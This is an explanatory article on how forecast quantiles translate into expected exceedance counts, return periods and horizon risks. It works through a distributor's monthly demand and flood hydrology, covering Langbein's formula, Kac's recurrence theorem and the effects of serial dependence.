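# From forecast quantiles to return periods: expected exceedance frequencies and what serial dependence changes

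## What does a forecast quantile say about how often it will be exceeded?

A forecast quantile is a level that a future quantity should stay at or below with a stated probability. Planners use high quantiles where falling short does more harm than a small excess, such as when stocking a warehouse for demand or building a flood wall for river flow. Many then restate the probability as an interval. If demand has a 5% chance of exceeding a level in any month, they say it exceeds that level "once in 20 months", and they call a flood with a 1% chance in any year the "100-year flood". This wording can suggest something about how one month relates to the next that the probability alone does not specify.

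A hypothetical distributor forecasts how many units of one product its customers will order next month. The forecast is a predictive distribution, which gives probabilities for all possible values of demand rather than a single number. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) report a broad consensus among scientists that predictions should take this form. F(y) is the probability that the forecaster gives to orders of y units or fewer. The quantile at level α is the smallest y at which F(y) is at least α. In this example, the 95th percentile, which is the quantile at α = 0.95, is 1,200 units.

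A month with orders above 1,200 is an exceedance, and p = 1 − F(1,200) is the exceedance probability, here 5%. Strictly, p can be a little lower, because demand comes in whole units and F rises in steps. If F(1,199) is 0.948 and F(1,200) is 0.953, the 95th percentile is still 1,200 but p is 4.7%. That difference is too small to matter in running a warehouse, but it is larger for a spare part that sells two a month on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unconnected events, the part's 95th percentile is five units and the chance of selling more than five is under 2%.

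The probability also applies to a particular period, in this case the month, so a month counts once however many bad days it contains. Hydrologists face the same issue with floods. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier, 2025) compares counting the years whose largest flood passes a level with counting every separate flood that passes it. If floods pass the level once a year on average, at random times, about 37% of years have no such flood and some have several. Flood years then come 1.58 years apart on average, while floods come one year apart. For rare floods the two intervals differ by only about half a year, which hardly matters when the interval is 50 years.

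### The expected number of exceedances

Twelve monthly forecasts, each with its 95th percentile, imply 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 exceedances a year on average. More generally, if the exceedance probabilities in n periods are p₁ to pₙ, the expected number of exceedances N is their sum:

E[N] = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

To see why, define a variable for each month that equals 1 if there is an exceedance and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is p. The number of exceedances in the year is the sum of the twelve variables, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the expected number is 12p. The LibreTexts chapter *Linearity of Expectation* states that "no independence is required" for adding expectations in this way.

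A set of University of Washington lecture slides gives the example of a hundred letters put at random into a hundred addressed envelopes. Each letter has one chance in a hundred of landing in its own envelope, so the expected number of correct letters is one, even though the letters are not independent. With only two letters, either both are right or both are wrong. The expected number is still one, although getting exactly one letter right is impossible.

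Suppose a distributor's demand depends on one large contract. In 5% of years the contract arrives and demand exceeds its 95th percentile in every month; in all other years it never does. Each month still has a 5% exceedance probability, so the average is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 exceedances a year, the same as for twelve independent months. The monthly probabilities determine this average but not how the exceedances are grouped, and the two cases call for very different preparations. The average is also different from the probability of at least one exceedance in a year, which is 5% in the contract case, not 60%.

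The probabilities can also differ from month to month. If the distributor stocks to the 90th percentile in four quiet months and to the 95th in the other eight, it should expect 4 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.8 exceedances a year. With a constant 5% chance each month, the expected number reaches one after 20 months, and so far "once in 20 months" can safely mean only that. The US Geological Survey does the same calculation for a million years on its public page *100 year flood*, where events with a 1% chance in any year should occur about 10,000 times. Such a long period is a sensible choice because it doesn't suggest that the events follow a timetable.

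### What calibration adds

The sum of the forecaster's probabilities predicts the actual number of exceedances only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) loosely defines calibrated forecasts as ones that users can take "at face value". If orders exceed the distributor's 95th percentile in 8% of months, the average is 0.96 exceedances a year, and the planner who counted on 0.6 will run short 60% more often than expected.

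A fairly weak kind of calibration is enough to make the expected number of exceedances correct. Resin and colleagues call it unconditional quantile calibration, which requires 95% of outcomes across all forecasts to fall at or below the forecast 95th percentile, with some allowance for discrete outcomes. Their stronger condition, quantile calibration, requires the same match among forecasts with the same 95th percentile. Suppose demand from the distributor's customers exceeds the 95th percentile with probability 2% in each of six quiet months, when the forecast level is low, and 8% in each of six busy months, when it is high. The expected number of exceedances per year is 6 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.08 = 0.6, which matches the correct total of 12 × 0.05. Checking only the yearly count would therefore reveal no problem, even though the level used to stock the warehouse for a busy month such as December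 is too low.

The 95th percentile of a forecast can be exceeded more than 5% of the time even when the forecast is made in good faith and conditions are steady. The obvious way to forecast next month's demand is to use the last 20 months of demand as the predictive distribution. The 95th percentile of those 20 values is the second largest. If months are independent, the distribution of demand stays the same and ties are negligible, next month's demand is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking of old and new values together. Two of those places are above the second-largest old value, so the probability of exceedance is 2/21, or about 9.5%. Twelve such forecasts a year lead to about 1.1 exceedances on average.

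Resin and colleagues show that a forecast made from a random sample in this way is still marginally calibrated, which means that for any level chosen in advance, say 1,200 units, the probability that the forecaster gives to staying at or below it is right on average. They also list a forecast with the opposite fault, right on average about its quantiles but wrong about levels chosen in advance. A planner who is told that a forecast "is calibrated" therefore needs to ask which of the two was checked. The answer matters more for very high levels, because a forecaster can pass the usual overall check, in which outcomes fall evenly across the forecast percentiles, and still be unreliable about extreme events, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* points out.

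### Serial dependence and stationarity

Serial dependence means that one period's outcome changes the probabilities for later ones. Koutsoyiannis, in *Special concepts of probability theory in geophysical applications*, gives the example of a river that carries 500 cubic metres a second. An hour later it will very probably carry close to 500, and it is most unlikely to carry half a cubic metre. Monthly demand depends less strongly on its recent values, but a strong October often makes a strong November more likely, since many of the same customers are still buying for the same reasons.

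A sequence is stationary if the joint probabilities of its values stay the same over time. For example, the chance of two months of high demand in a row must be the same this year as in ten years' time. Demand with a Christmas peak is not strictly stationary, and neither is the flow of a river with a wet season. Hydrologists often keep only one value a year, such as the largest flow, which removes the seasonal pattern and much of the dependence between values.

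Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015) explain in *One hundred years of return period* that conventional flood analysis assumes both stationarity and independence, and people easily mistake a failure of one for a failure of the other. If demand is stationary but serially dependent, the best forecast for next month moves up and down with recent orders. Over a short period this looks like changing conditions, even though the long-run probabilities have not changed. Volpi and colleagues think that most recent claims of non-stationarity in hydrology come from this confusion, which is a strong view and not the only one in the field.

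Serial dependence has little effect on the expected number of exceedances, but it makes that number harder to check. *Approximation and estimation of very small probabilities of multivariate extreme events* (2015) estimates the fraction of time that the sea spends in a dangerous state, using three-hourly records of waves and storm surge in which each value resembles the one before. The main effect of this dependence is a less precise estimate. Likewise, the distributor can estimate its true exceedance rate less precisely from sixty months of demand that moves in long swings than from sixty independent months.

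### Fixed levels and updated quantiles

The phrase "95th-percentile forecast" covers two practices. One is to choose a level once and keep it, as when the builders of a flood wall pick a height that the river should exceed in, say, 1% of years. The other is to forecast the quantile again each period. For example, a bank might calculate every evening the loss that the next day's trading should exceed with a probability of 1%, so its limit is higher in volatile markets and lower in calm ones.

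In the notation of *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026), the first practice fixes a threshold z and lets its exceedance probability, 1 − Fₜ(z), vary with the date t. The second fixes the probability and lets the quantile qₜ(α) vary. The random-sample forecast above got one of these right and the other wrong, so each practice needs its own check on past forecasts.

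Suppose a distributor's building holds 1,200 units, a size the owners chose because monthly demand exceeds it 5% of the time in the long run. After an unusually strong month, the chance that demand will exceed 1,200 might be 15% for the next month, 10% for the month after, then 7%, and 5% for each of the remaining nine. These probabilities add up to 0.77 expected exceedances over the coming year. After a weak month, the expected number would be below 0.6. The long-run average is still 0.6 a year, but it may be the wrong number to plan with at any given moment.

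The buyer could instead reorder each month up to a newly forecast 95th percentile, which may be 1,350 units after a strong month and 1,100 after a weak one. If the forecast uses all the relevant information from past months, demand has a 5% chance of exceeding that level every month. Dependence between months then changes the forecast level rather than making exceedances cluster. Real forecasts achieve this only partly, so banks and their supervisors test whether exceedances of an updated limit still cluster.

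Return-period language developed from the first practice. Kottegoda (1980), in *Statistical treatment of floods*, ties the return period to a fixed size of flood and notes that the 10-year flood is the 90th percentile of the yearly maxima. An updated quantile has no fixed size. One can still say that orders exceed the buyer's moving target once in 20 months on average, but no single amount is the "20-month demand".

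### Where the return period came from

Early flood formulas did not include frequencies. Benson (1962), in *Evolution of Methods for Evaluating the Occurrence of Floods*, describes how engineers plotted a region's peak flows against each river's drainage area and drew a line through or above the points. The line gave them a flow to design for, but they could not tell from it how often a larger flow would occur. Statistical methods arrived in about 1914. That year, the American engineer Weston Fuller argued in *Flood Flows* that the past frequency of great floods "gives the best indication of what may be expected in the future". Kottegoda traces the return period to that paper, as do Volpi and colleagues. Fuller's formula estimated the flood with a given return period from the average annual flood and a local coefficient, which Benson reports turned out to range from 0.7 to 4.5.

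The idea later spread well beyond engineering. The maps of the National Flood Insurance Program did much to popularize it in the United States, according to *From flood flows to flood maps* (2015), and the "hundred-year flood" became the standard way to talk about flood risk there.

The statistician E. J. Gumbel provided firmer theory in *The Return Period of Flood Flows* (Gumbel, 1941), which was followed by a widely used method based on extreme value theory. The method treats the largest daily flow of a year as the maximum of a large set of independent values. Benson objected early on that daily flows are serially dependent and that 365 of them are too few for the purpose.

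Gumbel openly stated a different condition in a passage that Volpi and colleagues quote with approval. He wrote that any such theory has to assume no systematic change of climate and no important change in the river basin, both during the years of record and during the years the forecast covers. For the distributor, losing its largest customer in March would be a comparable change. The 1,200 units estimated from earlier years would still be labelled the 95th percentile, but customers would order more than that in far fewer than 5% of months.

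## How is a tail probability converted into a return period when periods are independent?

Suppose the distributor keeps the fixed stock level of 1,200 units, demand exceeds it with a probability of 5% in every month, and demand in one month does not affect the probabilities for any other. This last assumption, independence, means that the probability of any sequence of months is the product of the monthly probabilities. For example, the probability of two months without an exceedance followed by a month with one is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.5%. The standard return-period formulas all come from products like this, so serial dependence makes most of them unreliable.

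### The gap between exceedances

The recurrence time K is the number of periods from one exceedance to the next. For K to equal k, the first k − 1 periods must pass without an exceedance and the next must bring one, so

P(K = k) = (1 − p)^(k−1) × p

The number of periods up to and including the first exceedance has a geometric distribution. Let m be its mean. At least one period must pass, and with probability 1 − p it contains no exceedance, leaving an average of m more periods to wait. Hence m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. The return period T is this mean, which is 20 months for the distributor and 100 years for a flood with a 1% chance in any year. "Once in 20 months" can therefore describe the average gap between exceedances as well as their expected number.

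Few gaps are close to the average. Each additional period in a gap multiplies its probability by 1 − p, so the most likely gap is a single period. For the distributor, a gap of one month has a probability of 5%, a gap of two months 4.75%, and a gap of exactly 20 months 1.9%. The National Academies' *Concepts of Probability in Hydrology* (1985) makes the same point about the 100-year flood. The single most likely year for it is the coming one, even though the average wait is 100 years. The paper attributes this apparent paradox to intuitions based on the normal curve, where the mean is also the most likely value.

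The median gap is the smallest k for which (1 − p)^k is at most one half. For small p it is about 0.69/p, or 14 months for the distributor and 69 years for the 100-year flood. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of gaps are very long. About one gap in twenty between 100-year floods lasts 300 years or more. Kottegoda gives the variance as (1 − p)/p², so the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p. In the two examples it is 19.5 months and 99.5 years, almost as large as the mean.

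The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* shows some of this spread in 98 years of floods on the Embarras River in Illinois, where the gaps between 10-year floods ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about 10. The Survey uses the record to show how irregular floods are, but the gaps are, if anything, slightly more regular than the geometric distribution predicts. With p = 10%, 27% of gaps should be three years or less, and a record with about nine gaps has about a 1-in-20 chance of containing none that short. This is weak evidence against independence, and it comes from only one river.

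The geometric distribution is also memoryless. If 30 years have passed without a 100-year flood, the chance of one next year is still 1% and the expected wait is still 100 years. The waiting time from an arbitrary present moment therefore has the same distribution as the recurrence time from one flood to the next. Each long gap between floods takes up more years than a short one, so a random moment is more likely to fall in it. The gap around a random moment averages 199 years, of which 99 have already passed and 100 are still to come. This is why the expected wait is 100 years rather than 50, which is half the average gap between floods. *Recurrence Interval of Geophysical Events* (1991) examines this property for large floods and rare earthquakes and finds the classical analysis of "somewhat limited value", because climate and geology do not stay as constant as the mathematics requires.

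### The risk over a planning horizon

A planner usually has a fixed horizon, such as the length of a lease, and wants to know the probability of at least one exceedance before it ends. All n periods pass without one with probability (1 − p)^n, so

horizon risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 26% chance of occurring at least once in 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage, and a 63% chance in 100 years. The US Geological Survey uses the 30-year figure to explain flood risk to homeowners. The National Academies calculate the chance of avoiding a flood instead, and find that a family that moves to the edge of the 100-year floodplain and plans to stay for 20 years has about an 80% chance of leaving before one comes.

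Horizon risk is always lower than the expected number of exceedances, np, when n is more than one. For a 100-year flood over 30 years, the expected number is 0.30 and the risk is 26%, because some 30-year periods contain several floods and the expected number counts each of them. The gap is small when np is small and grows with np. If the horizon equals the return period T, np is exactly 1, but the risk approaches about 63% as T grows, because (1 − 1/T)^T approaches 1/e, or about 37%. *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a table from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), lists the risk as 65% for a 10-year event within 10 years, 64% for a 25-year event within 25 years, and 63% for a 100-year event within 100 years.

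If periods are independent but have different exceedance probabilities, the probability of no exceedance is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If the distributor stocks to the 90th percentile in four months and to the 95th in the other eight, the chance of at least one exceedance in the year is 1 − 0.90⁴ × 0.95⁸, or 56%, and the expected number of exceedances is 0.8.

The full distribution of the number of exceedances N in n periods is binomial:

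P(N = j) = C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n periods have exceedances. Over a century, the 100-year flood has a 37% chance of not occurring, a 37% chance of occurring exactly once, and a 26% chance of occurring two or more times. When p is small and n is large, the Poisson distribution with mean np gives almost the same probabilities and is easier to calculate. Its probability of no exceedance is e^(−np). Kottegoda uses it to describe 10,000 years of floods, in which about 37 of the 100 centuries would have no 100-year flood, about 37 would have one, and the rest would have more.

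The same arithmetic explains why reports of two 100-year floods in successive years are common. At any one place, the chance of such floods in two given years is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. But the US Geological Survey measures rivers at more than 7,500 gauges. If each gauge has a 1% chance of a 100-year flood each year and years are independent, then on average 75 gauges record one each year, and 0.75 record one for the second year running. Gauges on neighbouring rivers flood together, so the repeats cluster in certain years, but this doesn't change the average because expected values add even when gauges are dependent.

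### Choosing a return period for a design

An engineer often starts from the other end, with a working life of n years and a risk R that the owner will accept over the whole of it. Solving the horizon formula for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n), and T = 1/p

TU Delft's *Return Period & Design Life*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, calculates the return period needed for a structure to have no more than a 5% chance of failure in 25 years. The result is about 488 years, almost twenty times the structure's working life. In a second chapter with the same title, TU Delft repeats the calculation with the Poisson distribution and finds no significant difference. The formula is then T = −n/ln(1 − R), where T is the return period, n is the working life in years and R is the acceptable probability of failure during that life. For small R, n/R is a good enough approximation. In this example it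 gives 500 years, which is slightly conservative.

Many return periods in building codes and hazard maps look oddly precise because they are calculated from a round probability and a round number of years. The maps in the California Department of Conservation's *Probabilistic Seismic Hazards Assessment* show the ground shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which corresponds to a 1 in 475 chance in any year. Return periods for dams, which may hold water for centuries, are longer. The National Academies calculate that the 1,000-year flood has a 10% chance of occurring within 100 years and the 10,000-year flood a 1% chance.

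Suppose the distributor wants at most a 10% chance of any shortage during a three-year lease. The 95th percentile is far too low, since the chance of at least one exceedance in 36 months is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The formula gives a monthly exceedance probability of 0.29% and a return period of 342 months, so the distributor needs the 99.7th percentile of monthly demand. However, sixty months of sales contain almost no direct evidence about a level that demand should exceed once in 28 years. The National Academies warn of the same difficulty with rivers, where records typically cover 30 to 80 years and extrapolation much beyond the 100-year flood is often unwise.

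### Months and years

A return period is ambiguous unless it specifies which periods it counts. If demand has a 5% chance of exceeding 1,200 units each month, exceedances are 20 months apart on average, or 1.67 years. The probability of at least one exceedance in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, so years with an exceedance are 1/0.46, or 2.2, years apart on average.

Both figures are correct. Months with an exceedance come 1.67 years apart on average, and years that contain such a month come 2.2 years apart. Their ratio, 1.3, is the average number of exceedances in a year that has any. If every shortage requires an emergency shipment, the distributor should budget for an average of 0.6 shipments a year. If a customer may cancel its contract after any year with a shortage, the relevant figure is the 46% probability of at least one shortage in a year.

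The contrast is sharper for shorter periods. Flying Colours Maths' blog post *Return Periods* considers a level with a 1-in-365 chance of exceedance on any day. Like a flood that comes once a year on average, it has a return period of 1.58 years under the annual definition. A one-year event under that definition would be certain to happen every year.

Because a probability cannot exceed 1, an annual return period cannot be less than one year, and it gives almost no information about common events. In Australian Rainfall and Runoff's *New ARR Probability Terminology*, which sets out terms for Australian flood engineers, rainfall that recurs six times a year on average has an annual exceedance probability of 99.75%, or a return period of 1.002 years. The guideline instead labels frequent events by the number of exceedances per year, so an event with a six-month average interval is called "2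 exceedances per year". It discourages using average intervals for frequent events in seasonal climates, where both exceedances may occur in one wet season, with none during the rest of the year.

### Langbein's formula

The hydrologist Walter Langbein gave the general conversion between counting only annual maxima, the largest flood of each year, and counting every separate flood. Analysts in his time obtained different frequencies for the same river depending on which method they used. Langbein (1949), in *Annual Floods and the Partial-Duration Flood Series*, showed that the difference was largely a matter of definition.

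His derivation takes a few lines. Let a river have n separate floods a year, and let ε be the expected number per year that exceed a certain level. Any one flood then exceeds the level with probability ε/n. If floods are independent, none of the n does so with probability (1 − ε/n)^n, which is close to e^(−ε) when ε is small compared with n. The average recurrence interval between single floods, or ARI, is 1/ε years. The return period T counts years with at least one such flood, and 1/T is the probability of a year like that. Therefore

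1/T = 1 − exp(−1/ARI)

An ARI of six months corresponds to a return period of 1.16 years, an ARI of two years to 2.54, and an ARI of ten years to 10.5. For rare floods, the return period is about half a year longer than the ARI because of rounding. The return period T is the average wait in whole years, including the year of the flood, while the ARI measures the same wait continuously. A rare flood is about equally likely to come at any point in its year, so rounding up to the end of that year adds six months on average.

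Langbein considered the difference between T and the ARI "inconsequential" above a recurrence interval of about five years, where T is 10% longer. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology treats the ARI as very close to the reciprocal of the annual probability above ten years, where the difference is 5%. Either rule is adequate for a flood wall, but neither helps with nuisance flooding or restoring a stream bed, which depend on floods that come every year or two. If an engineer finds from annual maxima that a level has a return period of two years and concludes that floods pass it 0.5 times a year, the true rate under Langbein's assumptions is 0.69, or 39% higher. Dell'Aira and Cancelliere (2026), in *Seventy-Five Years Underestimating Frequent Events*, find that many analysts still estimate frequent events from annual maxima alone.

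They also find that real data often depart from Langbein's curve, as Langbein himself had noticed. The few rivers he plotted tended to lie above the curve, with longer gaps between flood years than the formula predicted from the frequency of single floods. He attributed this to persistence, which groups the larger floods more closely than chance would.

### Extensions of the formula

The formula requires exceedances to follow a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. In their 2025 paper, Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier relax this requirement in three ways, two of which do not change the curve.

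Some rivers flood for more than one reason, such as snowmelt and hurricanes. If each cause produces its own independent Poisson process, the rates add, so 1/ARI (where ARI is the average recurrence interval) for all floods is the sum of 1/ARI for each cause. If snowmelt floods come every 10 years on average and hurricane floods every 20, floods of either kind come every 6.7 years on average, which Langbein's formula converts to a return period of 7.2 years. An engineer who fits one distribution to the mixture may get the wrong interval, but the error comes from the fit, not the conversion.

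The flood rate may also change over time. T and the ARI then become expected waits from a stated starting year, and Dell'Aira and colleagues conclude that they still follow Langbein's formula. They prove this for very frequent and very rare floods, and support it for the range in between with two numerical examples. The formula can't hold exactly for every kind of change. If a flood is impossible for one year and then happens immediately, the ARI is one year and T is two years, but the formula gives a T of 1.58 years. The approximation is reasonable for gradual trends.

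The extension that does move the curve is for counts that vary more than a Poisson process allows. In a Poisson process the variance of the yearly number of exceedances equals its mean, λ. In dry regions the variance is often larger, because years with several floods alternate with years that have none. Dell'Aira and colleagues write the variance as λ + ψλ², where ψ measures the extra variation, and use the negative binomial distribution for the counts. This distribution arises, for example, when floods are random within each year but the underlying rate varies between years in a particular way. The probability of a year without an exceedance becomes (1 + ψλ)^(−1/ψ), and since λ = 1/ARI,

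1/T = 1 − (1 + ψ/ARI)^(−1/ψ)

As ψ approaches zero this becomes Langbein's formula. With ψ = 0.8 and one exceedance a year on average, the variance is 1.8, 48% of years have no exceedance instead of 37%, and the return period rises from 1.58 to 1.92 years.

| ARI (years) | T under Langbein's formula (years) | T with ψ = 0.8 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 2.54 | 2.91 |
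| 5 | 5.52 | 5.91 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 100.5 | 100.9 |

A negative ψ describes counts that are more regular than chance would produce, such as floods on a river where a dam operator controls the releases. If each year has exactly two occasions for a flood, and each has a 50% chance of producing one, there is one flood a year on average, but only 25% of years have none and the return period falls to 1.33 years.

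Extra variation of this kind would explain why the points on Langbein's chart lie above the curve. Dell'Aira and colleagues suggest this as a possible interpretation and note that some later studies with the same pattern come from dry areas. The explanation fits, but other forms of grouping would also raise the points.

The pattern in the table, where the grouping of floods seems to stop mattering once they are rare, depends on the derivation's assumption that ψ stays the same however high the level is. For this to hold, each flood must have the same chance of passing the higher level, regardless of how large the year's other floods are. The assumption fails completely for the distributor with one large contract. Exceedances average 0.6 a year, so the mean interval is 1.67 years, but they all fall in the 5% of years when the contract arrives, and those years are 20 years apart on average.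 Langbein's formula gives a return period of 2.2 years, and the extended formula, with ψ chosen to match the variance of the yearly counts, gives 7.6 years.

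## What does serial dependence change, and what does it leave intact?

In any stationary sequence where exceedances keep recurring, the mean recurrence time is T = 1/p, however strongly one period depends on another. Hydrologists often treat independence as a condition for this formula because the usual derivation uses the geometric distribution, which requires independent periods. Dell'Aira and colleagues, for example, define the return period as the mean of a geometric distribution with a constant probability.

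A simple count makes this plausible. Suppose demand exceeds 1,200 units in 50 of 1,000 months, and these exceedances occur throughout the record. The roughly 50 gaps from one exceedance to the next cover nearly all of the 1,000 months, so they average about 20 months. Moving the exceedances closer together shortens some gaps and lengthens others, but it doesn't change their number or total length.

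Altmann and Kantz, in *Recurrence time analysis, long-term correlations, and extreme events*, apply this argument to earthquakes. The mean time between earthquakes above a given magnitude grows by a constant factor with each step in magnitude. They point out that this pattern, which other researchers had called remarkable, follows directly from the Gutenberg–Richter law, an empirical rule for how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises. The mean gap contains no further information about timing. Likewise, a distributor who finds that shortages have come 20 months apart on average has confirmed that p is about 5%, but has learned nothing about whether months are independent.

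### A short proof

Kac proved the result in *On the Notion of Recurrence in Discrete Stochastic Processes* (1947) while studying how long a physical system takes to return to an earlier state. The version below is slightly shorter than his.

Let w(n) be the probability that n successive periods all pass without an exceedance, with w(0) = 1. The period before those n quiet ones is either quiet too, which makes n + 1 quiet periods in a row, or an exceedance. Because the sequence is stationary, w(n) is the same wherever the n periods begin, so

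P(an exceedance, then n quiet periods) = w(n) − w(n+1)

Dividing by p gives the probability that the recurrence time K is longer than n, given that an exceedance has just happened. The mean of a whole-number variable that is at least 1 equals the sum of P(K > n) over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Therefore

E[K] = {[w(0) − w(1)] + [w(1) − w(2)] + [w(2) − w(3)] + …} / p

Everything cancels except the first term, which is 1, and the limit that w(n) approaches as n grows. Call this limit w(∞). It is the probability that no exceedance ever comes, and

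E[K] = [1 − w(∞)] / p

If w(∞) = 0, the mean recurrence time is 1/p. This result doesn't require independence, because no step of the proof multiplies the probabilities of different periods.

Hydrologists arrived at the result separately and much later. In 2015, Volpi and colleagues presented what they called the first general proof, and credited E. H. Lloyd with a 1970 proof for Markov chains. *Save hydrological observations! Return period estimation without data decimation* (Volpi, Fiori and colleagues, 2019) still described the result as "not very well-known". The 2015 proof drops the term w(∞) without comment, which is harmless for rivers but not for every stationary sequence.

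Carnegie Mellon University's *Random Times and Their Properties*, a chapter of lecture notes, proves that the mean recurrence time is 1/p if and only if w(∞) is zero. Its counterexample is a system that has two parts and can never move between them. For the distributor, this would be a large contract that lasts forever. The distributor has the contract with probability 5%, in which case every month is an exceedance, and otherwise no month is. This sequence is stationary and p is 5%, but w(∞) is 0.95. The mean recurrence time is therefore (1 − 0.95)/0.05, or one month, which is correct because each exceedance is followed by another the next month.

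The result also holds for seasonal data, which are not strictly stationary. The 2019 paper shows that if the exceedance probabilities repeat in a yearly cycle, the mean gap is the reciprocal of their average over the year. If the distributor stocks to the 90th percentile in four months and to the 95th in the other eight, the average exceedance probability is 0.8/12, or 6.7%, and the mean gap is 15 months.

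The one-year contract that arrives in 5% of years and causes an exceedance in every month is a more extreme case. Each contract year contains eleven one-month gaps between exceedances. If contract years are independent of each other, the gap from December to the January of the next contract year averages 229 months. The mean of all twelve gaps is (11 + 229)/12, or exactly 20 months, although very few gaps are close to that length.

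### A two-state Markov chain

In a two-state Markov chain, each period is either an exceedance or quiet, and the probabilities for the next period depend only on the present one. Suppose the overall exceedance probability p is 0.1, and the probability of an exceedance right after another is 0.5. The probability of an exceedance after a quiet period must then be 1/18, or about 5.6%, to keep the overall rate at 10%, since 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1/18 = 0.1.

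After an exceedance, the next one comes in the following period half the time. Otherwise, there is one quiet period, and the next exceedance comes an average of 18 periods after that. The mean recurrence time is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 10 periods, which agrees with the theorem.

From an arbitrary present moment, the next period is an exceedance with a probability of 0.1. If it isn't, the average wait is again 1 + 18 periods. The mean waiting time is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 19 = 17.2 periods, which is 72% longer than the mean recurrence time. Writing a for the probability that one exceedance follows another, the general formula is

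mean waiting time = 1 + (1 − p)² / [p(1 − a)]

The table compares the chain with independent periods that have the same exceedance probability.

| | Independent periods | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recurrence time | 10 | 10 |
| Median recurrence time | 7 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of recurrence time | 9.5 | 15.3 |
| Mean waiting time | 10 | 17.2 |
| Expected exceedances in ten periods, arbitrary start | 1 | 1 |
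| Ten-period risk, arbitrary start | 65% | 46% |
| Ten-period risk, just after an exceedance | 65% | 70% |
| Ten-period risk, just after a quiet period | 65% | 44% |
| Chance of three or more exceedances in ten periods, arbitrary start | 7% | 14% |

The horizon risk is one minus the probability that all ten periods are quiet. From an arbitrary start, that probability is 0.9 × (17/18)⁹, or 54%, so the risk is 46%. Just after an exceedance, the probability is 0.5 × (17/18)⁹, or 30%, so the risk is 70%.

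Clustering therefore lowers the risk for a planner who starts at an arbitrary time and raises it for one who starts just after an exceedance. The expected number of exceedances from an arbitrary start is 1 in both columns of the table, but exceedances in the chain come in groups, so ten-period stretches with at least one exceedance contain 2.2 on average, compared with 1.5 under independence. A distributor that can absorb one bad month but not three in a row should worry more about the chain, even though its ten-period risk is lower.

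Volpi and colleagues warn that dependence can make the probability of failure much larger than the return period suggests, but they are measuring risk from the time of an exceedance. That starting point is appropriate when, for example, a structure that a flood has just destroyed must be rebuilt urgently. Most plans start at a time unrelated to the last exceedance. For these plans, when exceedances cluster, the independent formula overstates the chance of at least one exceedance but understates the expected number if any occur.

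### What counts as a recurrence

Half of the recurrence times in the chain are a single period, which many people would see as the same event continuing. Kac discusses an alternative definition by the physicist Marian Smoluchowski, who ignored these immediate repeats and divided the number of quiet periods by the number of unbroken quiet spells. In the Markov chain this gives 0.9/0.05, or 18 periods. Runs of exceedances last two periods on average, so a new run starts every 20 periods on average.

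The choice matters most when observations are frequent. Kac notes that the mean recurrence time shrinks towards zero as the interval between observations shrinks, because a state is almost always followed by itself. He calls this a "fake recurrence". Suppose a river floods for three days at a time, and the floods begin 300 days apart on average. The river is above its banks in 1% of hours, so the mean recurrence time is 100 hours, or about four days. That figure is correct for hours, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how often the river floods.

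### Why an arbitrary moment tends to fall in a long gap

The mean waiting time differs from the mean recurrence time because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap between events, such as 100-year floods, than in a short one. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) compares the moment to a dart, which is twice as likely to land in an interval twice as long.

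If the present moment falls in a gap of k periods, the next exceedance is equally likely to be 1, 2, … or k periods away, so the average wait is (k + 1)/2. Weighting each gap by its length and averaging gives

mean waiting time = (T + 1)/2 + σ²/(2T)

where T is the mean recurrence time and σ² is the variance of recurrence times. The variance in the Markov chain is 234, so the mean wait is 5.5 + 234/20 = 17.2 periods. Under independence the variance is 90 and the mean wait is 5.5 + 90/20 = 10. The gap around an arbitrary moment averages 33.4 periods in the chain, more than three times the mean of all gaps.

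Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021), in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, explain the same effect with buses. In continuous time the formula becomes

mean waiting time = (T/2) × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. If buses run exactly on time, CV is 0 and a passenger who arrives at random waits half the gap between buses. If buses arrive as a Poisson process, CV is 1 and the passenger waits a full average gap. With more variable gaps the wait is longer still. For one very uneven distribution with a CV of √5, Pal and colleagues give a mean wait of 1.6 average gaps, but they forgot to square the CV. Their own formula gives three.

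The formula doesn't need their assumption that successive gaps are independent, as the gaps in a two-state Markov chain are. *Optimal time estimation and the clock uncertainty relation for stochastic processes* (2024) derives the distribution of the wait when gaps are identically distributed but not independent, and the result depends only on the distribution of a single gap.

Dependence can also make exceedances more regular, which makes the mean wait shorter than the mean gap. If the only exceedances come from one customer who places a huge order exactly every 20 months, the mean wait from an arbitrary month is 10.5 months. The mean wait is at least as long as the mean gap only if the variance of the gaps is at least (1 − p)/p², its value under independence. Volpi and colleagues omit this condition and state that the mean wait is always at least as long. Clustered exceedances, the usual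 case in hydrology, meet the condition, but orders from a customer who restocks on a schedule may not.

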